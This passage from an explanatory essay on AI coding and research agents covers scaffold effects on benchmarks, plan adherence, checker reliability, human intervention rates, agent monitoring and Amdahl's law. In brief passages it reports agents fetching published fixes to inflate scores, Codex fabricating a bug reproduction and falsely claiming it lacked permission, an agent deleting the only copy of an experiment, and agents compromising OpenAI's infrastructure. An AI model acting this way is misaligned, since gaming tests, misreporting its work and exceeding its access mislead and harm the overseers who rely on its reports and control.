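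Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured the effect of luck directly by repeating runs with nothing changed. They also tested seven models in three scaffolds: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which has one command-line tool and no way to shorten the record. Four of the models produced these results on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where a range covers repeated runs.

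| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10–11 | 13–15 | 11 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 19–22 | 18–20 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23–24 | 20–21 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36–37 | 37 | 38 |

Switching from the weakest of these models to the strongest added more than 20 solved tasks, while no scaffold was consistently best. Changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of the tasks in the median comparison, and so did running the same scaffold again.

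A few combinations did show real differences. On 445 easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. Liu and Han connect this to answers that OpenCode did not continue after they hit a length limit. That is a fault in the scaffold, so a user would have been wrong to blame the model's planning.

Tools can also raise a score without improving the agent. In early runs with internet access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts fetched the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the agents off from the network.

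The differences between scaffolds are often small elsewhere too. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), gives scores between 84.1% and 90.6% for that model in eight scaffold configurations on a version of Terminal-Bench. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 tasks in Anthropic's scaffold and a neutral one, and found no clear winner on average. Anthropic's scaffold scored 9 points lower on work in code repositories but 24 points higher on programming-contest problems, although there were only 19 of those.

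The very large gaps may come partly from poor connections between scaffold and benchmark. Liu and Han cite a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. Once a scaffold connects properly and keeps enough of the record, further engineering seems to affect cost more than success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites an extreme case in which Claude Opus 4.5 used 65 times as many input tokens in one scaffold as in another and scored 5.7 points lower.

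### Plans that agents write and then abandon

Fan and colleagues tested a written plan as a remedy for weak planning. The model wrote the plan before its first action and could update it, and the scaffold showed it the plan again on every turn. Weaker models solved more tasks with the plan because their runs lasted long enough to attempt an edit. For stronger models, the plan mainly cut redundant checking after the edit, which saved money but hardly changed their success rate. Either the stronger models already planned well enough for these tasks, or their plans had flaws that writing them down could not fix.

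*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* examines whether agents follow such plans. It tests the two setups described earlier, one where the plan is only in the prompt and one where a matching executor enforces it, and a third where the agent declares no plan.

In runs where the plan was only in the prompt, a program checked whether the agent had carried out its declared steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. Across three models, agents kept to their plans in 12% to 25% of runs on SWE-bench Verified, 22% to 27% on the household tasks of ALFWorld, and 28% to 68% on two sets of website tasks. They kept to longer plans less often. For the Qwen model on software tasks, the share fell from 22% for plans of four or five steps to 6% for plans of eight to ten.

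These figures are rough, because it isn't always clear whether an action counts as a planned step. Two people who judged 100 of the household runs agreed on only 71. Leaving a plan can also be the right decision, such as when an agent plans to edit the calls to `connect` and then learns about the old database.

To see what enforcement adds, the researchers also ran every type of plan on every task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

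| How the agent worked | Household, DeepSeek | Software, DeepSeek | Software, Qwen | Software, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No declared plan | 44.0 | 38.4 | 17.9 | 12.7 |
| Plan in the prompt only | 48.0 | 36.0 | 22.3 | 12.6 |
| Enforced, fixed in advance | 55.6 | 37.2 | 30.3 | 24.7 |
| Enforced, revised along the way | 63.3 | 39.5 | 23.9 | 17.0 |
| Enforced, subgoals given to workers | 84.0 | 44.2 | 33.0 | 29.0 |
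| Several plans tried, best result kept | 91.8 | 40.0 | 29.6 | 21.1 |

The paper's largest gains, including the rise from 48% to 92% on the household tasks, come from comparing a plan in the prompt with the best-performing type of enforced plan. On the software tasks, enforcing a fixed plan nearly doubled Gemma's score (the weakest model) but raised DeepSeek's (the strongest) by only about a point. Splitting the job into subgoals worked best on those tasks for all three models.

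Extra attempts explain some of the success in the last row, since that method carried out about three plans per task. When the researchers gave the planless agent three attempts and the same judge, it improved but still finished 12 to 38 points behind on the household tasks.

The models' choices of plan type worked no better than the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks. A separate model also rated the household plans, and its ratings barely predicted success, with a correlation of at most 0.18. A highly rated plan is therefore weak evidence that the agent will succeed, at least on tasks where it discovers most of the facts by acting.

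### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional puzzle games from ARC Prize, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks. The games come without instructions, so a player has to try actions, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. The benchmark therefore tests exploration and planning together. The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people.

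*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives results for two scaffolds. "Reasoning effort" is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. The model receives everything it needs to solve the game but has to decide what to write in its notes for later turns. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's context management, which carries the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and replaces older material with a condensed version when the conversation gets long (compaction).

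Suppose a model playing a game reasons on turn 12 that a door opens only after it pushes two blocks, and decides to push the left one first. If the scaffold discards this reasoning and the model noted only "pushed left block", the model has to work out the rule again on turn 13. If the scaffold keeps the reasoning, the model can push the right block straight away.

OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and switching on compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it wrote to a sixth. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC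 Prize's own results for Astra show an effect in the same direction.

A scaffold can turn an apparent failure of planning into near-perfect play, so it isn't true in general that scaffolds can't make up for a lack of planning ability. The Provider Adapter did this by letting Astra keep the plans and discoveries it had already made, not by planning for the model. Before concluding from a long, failed run that a model can't plan, we need to know whether the scaffold let it remember its plan.

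ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Deciding what to write down is also useful in real work, and Astra was much better at it than its predecessor. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different scaffolds. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. Good context management also helped the older model less. It reached only 38.3%, although on a different set of games.

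Other results differ on how much a scaffold can add. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, the software maker Strands Agents claims that its scaffold raised Claude Opus 5's score on that benchmark from an official 30.16% to 99.95%. Because Strands Agents built the scaffold, the claim needs an independent check. One prize-winning entry in a competition that ARC Prize (2026) runs on the same benchmark got its best score with all its extra components switched off.

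The games are also much tidier than software work, because their rules never change and each has a definite goal. An agent that remembers everything it has seen in the invoice service may still have no way to tell which repair is right.

### Persistence and discernment

The essay *“Intelligence” → “Relentless, Creative Resourcefulness”* describes relentlessness as the ability to keep making attempts after failing, and suggests that language models are bad at it. Readers replied that persistence is easy to add from outside, because a program can prompt the model to try again. In their view, models lack discernment, the ability to tell which of many attempts deserves more effort. One reader objected that models already persist with hopeless approaches until they are completely stuck. This is also a failure of discernment, and AutoGPT is a good example.

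Recent coding agents rarely seem to fail by giving up. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Agents wrote 1.6 to 2 times as much text in the typical failed run as in the typical solved one. Hard tasks probably account for some of the extra text, since agents take longer on them and fail more often, but the agents did keep working.

A short calculation shows why persistence is not enough. Suppose each attempt is right with probability $p$. A checker accepts a right attempt with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$, and the agent tries again until the checker accepts something. The chance that the accepted attempt is right is

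$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. By retrying, the agent reaches an answer that the checker accepts, but only a better checker or better attempts make that answer more likely to be right.

| Checker | Right when $p$ = 40% | Right when $p$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95% of right and 5% of wrong attempts | 93% | 50% |
| Accepts 95% of right and 50% of wrong attempts | 56% | 9% |
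| Accepts right and wrong attempts equally often | 40% | 5% |

Even with the good checker, half of the accepted attempts at the hard task are wrong, because the checker receives so many more wrong attempts. The formula assumes that attempts are independent. If they share a mistake that the checker can't detect, retrying helps even less.

The study of declared plans allows a rough test of the argument. In one analysis, the researchers counted a task as solved if any of the agent's first three choices of plan succeeded, which is like having a perfect checker. In the method that tried several plans, a model instead judged the finished attempts without seeing the benchmark's hidden tests.

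| Model and tasks | Three choices, perfect checker | About three plans, model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, household | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen, household | 87.3% | 79.6% |
| Gemma, household | 87.3% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek, software | 54.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen, software | 43.8% | 29.6% |

The gaps suggest that the agents often produced a correct repair that a model judging their work would not have picked out, though they do not measure discernment exactly, because the two columns come from different attempts. DeepSeek came close to the perfect checker on the household tasks, where the record usually shows whether an object has reached the right place, but was 14 points short of it on software. Gemma's large gap on the household tasks suggests that discernment also depends on the model, so a better model could reduce the need for outside help.

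External checkers supply some of the missing discernment. Examples include Scout's gains from choosing among finished attempts and the propose-and-verify systems from planning research. Coding agents can also use ordinary tests. For all three models in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, agents that ran a test after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task. Agents may be more likely to test when the work is going well, so the tests may not have caused all of the difference.

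Strong models can even build their own checkers. In a separate experiment reported by ARC Prize, the scaffold supplied only a sandbox, an isolated place to run code, and Astra worked out what to check. While playing a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote programs to find routes and predict the patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

Scaffolds are limited more by what a check can detect than by how long an agent will keep trying. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that recovery depended on the task and its feedback rather than on the scaffold. A scaffold for the invoice repair could keep the agent working until a test invoice had gone out. Either replacing the old database or going back to version 2 of the library would pass that check, but the check can't show which one the company wants.

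## What people still do when agents write the code

Somebody at the company has to choose between the two repairs. A few years ago, that person would also have coded the repair. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this changed for its own staff. Until 2023, they wrote the code themselves. From 2023 to 2025, they copied short snippets from chatbots into a text editor. Agents then began to write and edit code on their own, sometimes whole files. Unlike a completion tool's suggestion, an agent's code can run before anyone has read it.

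Agents do a large amount of this work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accounts for 4.5% of all public commits (saved changes) on GitHub, or about 2.6 million a week. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than people there worked, according to the company's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

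Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that by the time of OpenAI's November update, each of the company's researchers was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. A researcher who spent a whole eight-hour day checking that work would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of it. People can't supervise at this scale by reading every step, so they have to choose which steps to check.

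### What researchers delegate

OpenAI classifies its agents' work using an Epoch AI scheme that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. Agent use grew in every phase between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs grew notably after that. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

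That small share is weak evidence that agents plan badly, because OpenAI measured it in tokens, and a one-page plan can direct weeks of coding. Researchers may also prefer to do the planning themselves. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

The November update also covered who came up with the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers responsible for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they considered central, and said models had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the update, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training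 stages and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

These accounts rely on researchers' memories of who thought of what, which is hard to reconstruct after a conversation. Some of the researchers told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that needs close review before anyone scales it up. One had no confidence that people would stay ahead of agents in generating ideas for much longer.

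### How often people step in

The companies' figures on how often agents need help are all self-reported. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each session succeeded, and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. It grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

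This figure covers only successful tasks, not those that failed despite help. It also combines different kinds of help. In the invoice repair, a programmer might point out that the patch is wrong or mention that the company will retire the database next month. Either comment could lead to success, but only the first corrects a mistake by the agent.

Agents sometimes needed help even with short tasks. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam reads OpenAI's chart as showing that agents succeeded without intervention on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that their success rate was 80% for tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and sees no clear improvement in that task length by July.

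OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, the November update, gives estimated rates of success without help on longer tasks:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate, as Infobae notes. Such changes can make the overall success rate much higher even if agents don't improve at any task. For example, if agents succeed on 70% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks, their overall success rate is 25% when monitoring makes up a tenth of the tasks and coding the rest, but 45% when the two are evenly split.

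Monitoring grew during 2026, so this concern is realistic. But OpenAI also says that researchers began delegating higher-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. Without the rates for each kind of task in both months, we can't tell how much of the rise was due to better agents.

In the same update, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a trained model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, a TechRadar article (Udinmwen, 2026), reports the last figure as a 75% failure rate. That overstates the failures, because the remaining 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in. The headline also refers to "core software engineering", which covers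 much more than inference code.

Even so, the 25% figure doesn't fit well with the claim that agents write code well and fail at other things. One possible explanation is that inference code takes a lot of planning and diagnosis, since it has to run fast on particular hardware and work with many other systems. Monitoring may be easier because a training run gives the agent a steady stream of measurements. The percentages don't show whether either explanation is right.

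Naam compares the 15 minutes with METR's estimate that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of three to four hours at the same success rate. That is 12 to 16 times as long, though he acknowledges that the tasks differ. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google.

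Some of the gap may come from how people estimate task lengths. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume an expert, a three-hour METR task might count as little as 18 minutes by OpenAI's measure. That would explain most of the gap without assuming that the agents lack ability.

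### Who leads the work

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, as described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, uses another scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

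In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and none of it was fully autonomous. People therefore still directed the AI closely in at least 64% of the work, where it collaborated but did not lead.

Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company concedes that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk. The index records who led a piece of work, not whether the result was right, so the 26% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46% or 35%.

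How much supervision an agent gets also depends on its users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that in the longest-running Claude Code sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. These are minutes of agent time, so they can't be compared with METR's figures. The increase didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that existing models could work more independently than their users let them.

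Experienced users were also more likely to approve the agent's actions automatically, but they interrupted it more often. They seem to check fewer steps in advance and rely more on stopping the agent when something looks wrong. The number of interventions therefore depends on people's habits as well as the agent's ability. A cautious programmer who steps in early may prevent a failure or interrupt an agent that was about to fix the problem itself.

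### When the agent can't find the cause

People sometimes step in because the agent has failed to diagnose a fault, but OpenAI's staff say that coding agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that received those requests instead.

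The company calls the first of these reports anecdotal. The fall in requests shows that researchers ask people less often, but not how often agents find the true cause. A researcher who gets a usable answer from an agent has no reason to post a request. The requests that still reach people may be the hardest. Internal infrastructure also suits agents unusually well, because they can read the code and logs and rerun a failed job.

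Luu had a much worse experience in mid-2025 with the fault described earlier, for which Codex fabricated a reproduction. The fault was in how an interface responded to its user, and the code had no tests. Luu asked Codex to find which change between two dates had introduced the fault. Codex first named a change made after the second date, which was impossible, and then one or two others that were obviously wrong. Its next answer looked plausible, and when Luu challenged it to prove or disprove that answer, Codex claimed to have written a test that confirmed it.

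Luu's early replies contained no information about the fault. They ruled out only answers that Luu could immediately see were wrong, so a plausible wrong answer could pass, as with any weak checker. A test that ran the real program before and after each change would have worked much better, but nobody had written one.

### Facts that only people have

An agent may diagnose a fault correctly and still do the wrong thing because it doesn't know what the company needs. Edward Yang's blog post *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* gives the example of a request for a simple command-line calculator. A programmer who wanted a short script would be baffled to also get automated tests, a crash reporter and a system for collecting usage data. But if the programmer planned to release the calculator to the public, leaving out the tests would be negligent. The request is the same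 in both cases, so the agent can't tell from the wording which program to write.

Yang argues that much of a senior engineer's value lies in knowing which of these situations a project is in. A senior engineer hired to lead a project lasting several years starts by reading documents, reviewing code, talking to people, watching how colleagues handle emergencies and taking on small jobs. Most users would find it strange if a coding agent asked about partner teams and the organisation's priorities for the next six months.

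He considers three ways of closing the gap. The first is to write down all the relevant background, but someone would have to do this again for each project. The second is to give the agent general instructions for gathering the background itself, but some of it exists only in people's heads, and general advice tends to be less useful than specific advice. The third is for a model to keep learning on the job, as a new employee does. It would then face the same delays as the employee, since neither can learn the effects of a release until after it happens.

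The second approach is also difficult because the agent has to decide which facts are worth looking for, and it needs some background on the company to do that. In the invoice repair, it might read every file in the repository and never suspect that the manager of another team plans to retire the database. GPT-5 accepted most of the impossible tasks that lacked information, which suggests that agents are not yet good at noticing such gaps.

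Researchers could test how much missing context matters by giving an agent the facts its supervisor knows and seeing whether it then completes the job. Yang offers an argument but no such data. He expects progress on long tasks to stop following the current trend once jobs require more context than a scaffold can supply while the agent works.

He also points out that an agent able to behave like a senior engineer may still not do so, because its users ask for a helpful assistant. Users who want quick results may not tolerate a week of questions.

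### Reports of success that nobody can trust

People also check agents' work because an agent's claim to have finished is poor evidence that it has. When Luu asked for a video made in the complete test environment, Codex falsely claimed that it lacked permission. It offered to record the fault with a different browser tool, which led to the fake reproduction. Luu would have lost less time if the agent had merely failed to find the cause, because there would have been no false proof to refute. An agent may also do damage while meeting its stated goal, like the agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space.

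At work, Luu built a system that turns customers' support requests into proposed code changes. A person reviews each change, and the team so far knows of no false positives (fixes proposed for faults that didn't exist). The agents start from a fault that a customer encountered, and they try to add tests that would find it again. In the fabricated case, the agent had no test and no way to learn from the person that an answer was right. Luu doesn't say how many changes the system has proposed, so Luu's account shows only that such a system can work.

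Luu is comfortable releasing agents' code without human review if the testing is good enough. This view comes from working at Centaur, a small maker of computer processors that did not review code by default. About 1,000 machines generated and ran tests around the clock for some 20 designers and 20 test engineers, and the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible fault a year. People at Centaur still did a great deal of checking, since half of these engineers worked on testing, but they put their effort into the tests instead of reading each other's code.

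Agents can't yet take over that work completely. Em Chu, a compiler engineer whom Luu quotes, describes the tests agents write as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". Luu had more success asking models for fuzzers, which feed software large numbers of random inputs. These often found serious faults within minutes, but they left out basic cases that even a person writing a fuzzer in a hurry would have covered, and the models needed a lot of direction to do better.

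Agents can check one another's work to some extent. Luu found that having independent agents repeat an alleged bug reproduction substantially reduced false positives, as did requiring a video and having agents examine both the video and the code that produced it. How the agents are arranged seems to matter at least as much as which model they use. One of Luu's acquaintances spent a day sorting through security reports from Claude Mythos, many of them worthless, while Luu found a long series of real bugs with what was probably a weaker model. Still, Luu has not managed to build a group of agents that keeps improving software without feedback from people or from the behaviour of the released product.

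### Permission and responsibility

A company may also restrict an agent that is able to do the work. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

After early evidence on August 7 suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted the model to research environments with higher security. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. OpenAI restricted Astra because of what it might be able to do, so better planning or troubleshooting would not have prevented the restriction and might have led to a stricter one.

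People who are responsible for agents still have work to do, even when the agents have permission to act. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring program checked every action before the agent took it, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second program flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. Only about 50 of these reached a person, though Anthropic remains responsible for what all the agents do.

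A small company has the same problem. If its repaired service charges a customer twice, the customer will expect an answer from somebody at the company, so that person has a reason to check a test invoice even if the agent is usually right. How closely they check should depend on how much damage a mistake could do.

### How much faster the whole job gets

If people keep part of the work, that part limits how much time agents can save. The rule is known as Amdahl's law. Let $f$ be the share of the original time that goes into work an agent can speed up, and let $k$ be how many times faster that work becomes. The speed-up of the whole job is

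$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}.$$

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and agents do 70 hours of that work ten times faster. Those 70 hours shrink to 7 and the other 30 are unchanged, so the project takes 37 hours, which is about 2.7 times faster. Even if the agents' part took no time, the remaining 30 hours would limit the speed-up to about 3.3 times.

| Share of the work that gets faster | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
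|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10.0 |

Decisions, diagnosis and checks still take people 30 hours, exactly as long as before, but they now make up 81% of the 37-hour project, up from 30%. An observer might mistake this larger share for a sign that agents had made the work harder. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of effort in its own research too.

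The calculation assumes that agents create no new work. If checking their code adds 14 hours, the project takes 51 hours, which is only about twice as fast as before. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, and that the company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. Better checks, like those at Centaur, might shorten reviews, but somebody would have to build them first.

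Amdahl's law also assumes that the mix of work is fixed, but the mix can change when code takes less effort to produce. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years from 2021 to 2024. Each project probably contains more code now, since otherwise they would be finishing eight times as many projects. Researchers may be trying things that used to take too much work, or agents may be writing longer code than people would.

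Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the eightfold rise to estimate how much coding agents increase a researcher's output. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and found that agents more than doubled output in every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Only Claude has checked the mathematics, and the true gain could be smaller if agents write wordier code.

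In one survey, OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that 60 people with agents produce about as much as 100 without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. In answer to a separate question, the researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power. These questions were hypothetical, and people who like a tool may overestimate how much it helps them. In another survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer's help plus a 2024 model.

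Counts of activity are easier to collect than estimates of output. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since the company began tracking them in January 2025. The company's supply of computing power had also grown, so agents may not account for the whole increase. As code becomes easier to produce, a shortage of computing power could delay research even if agents needed no help from people.
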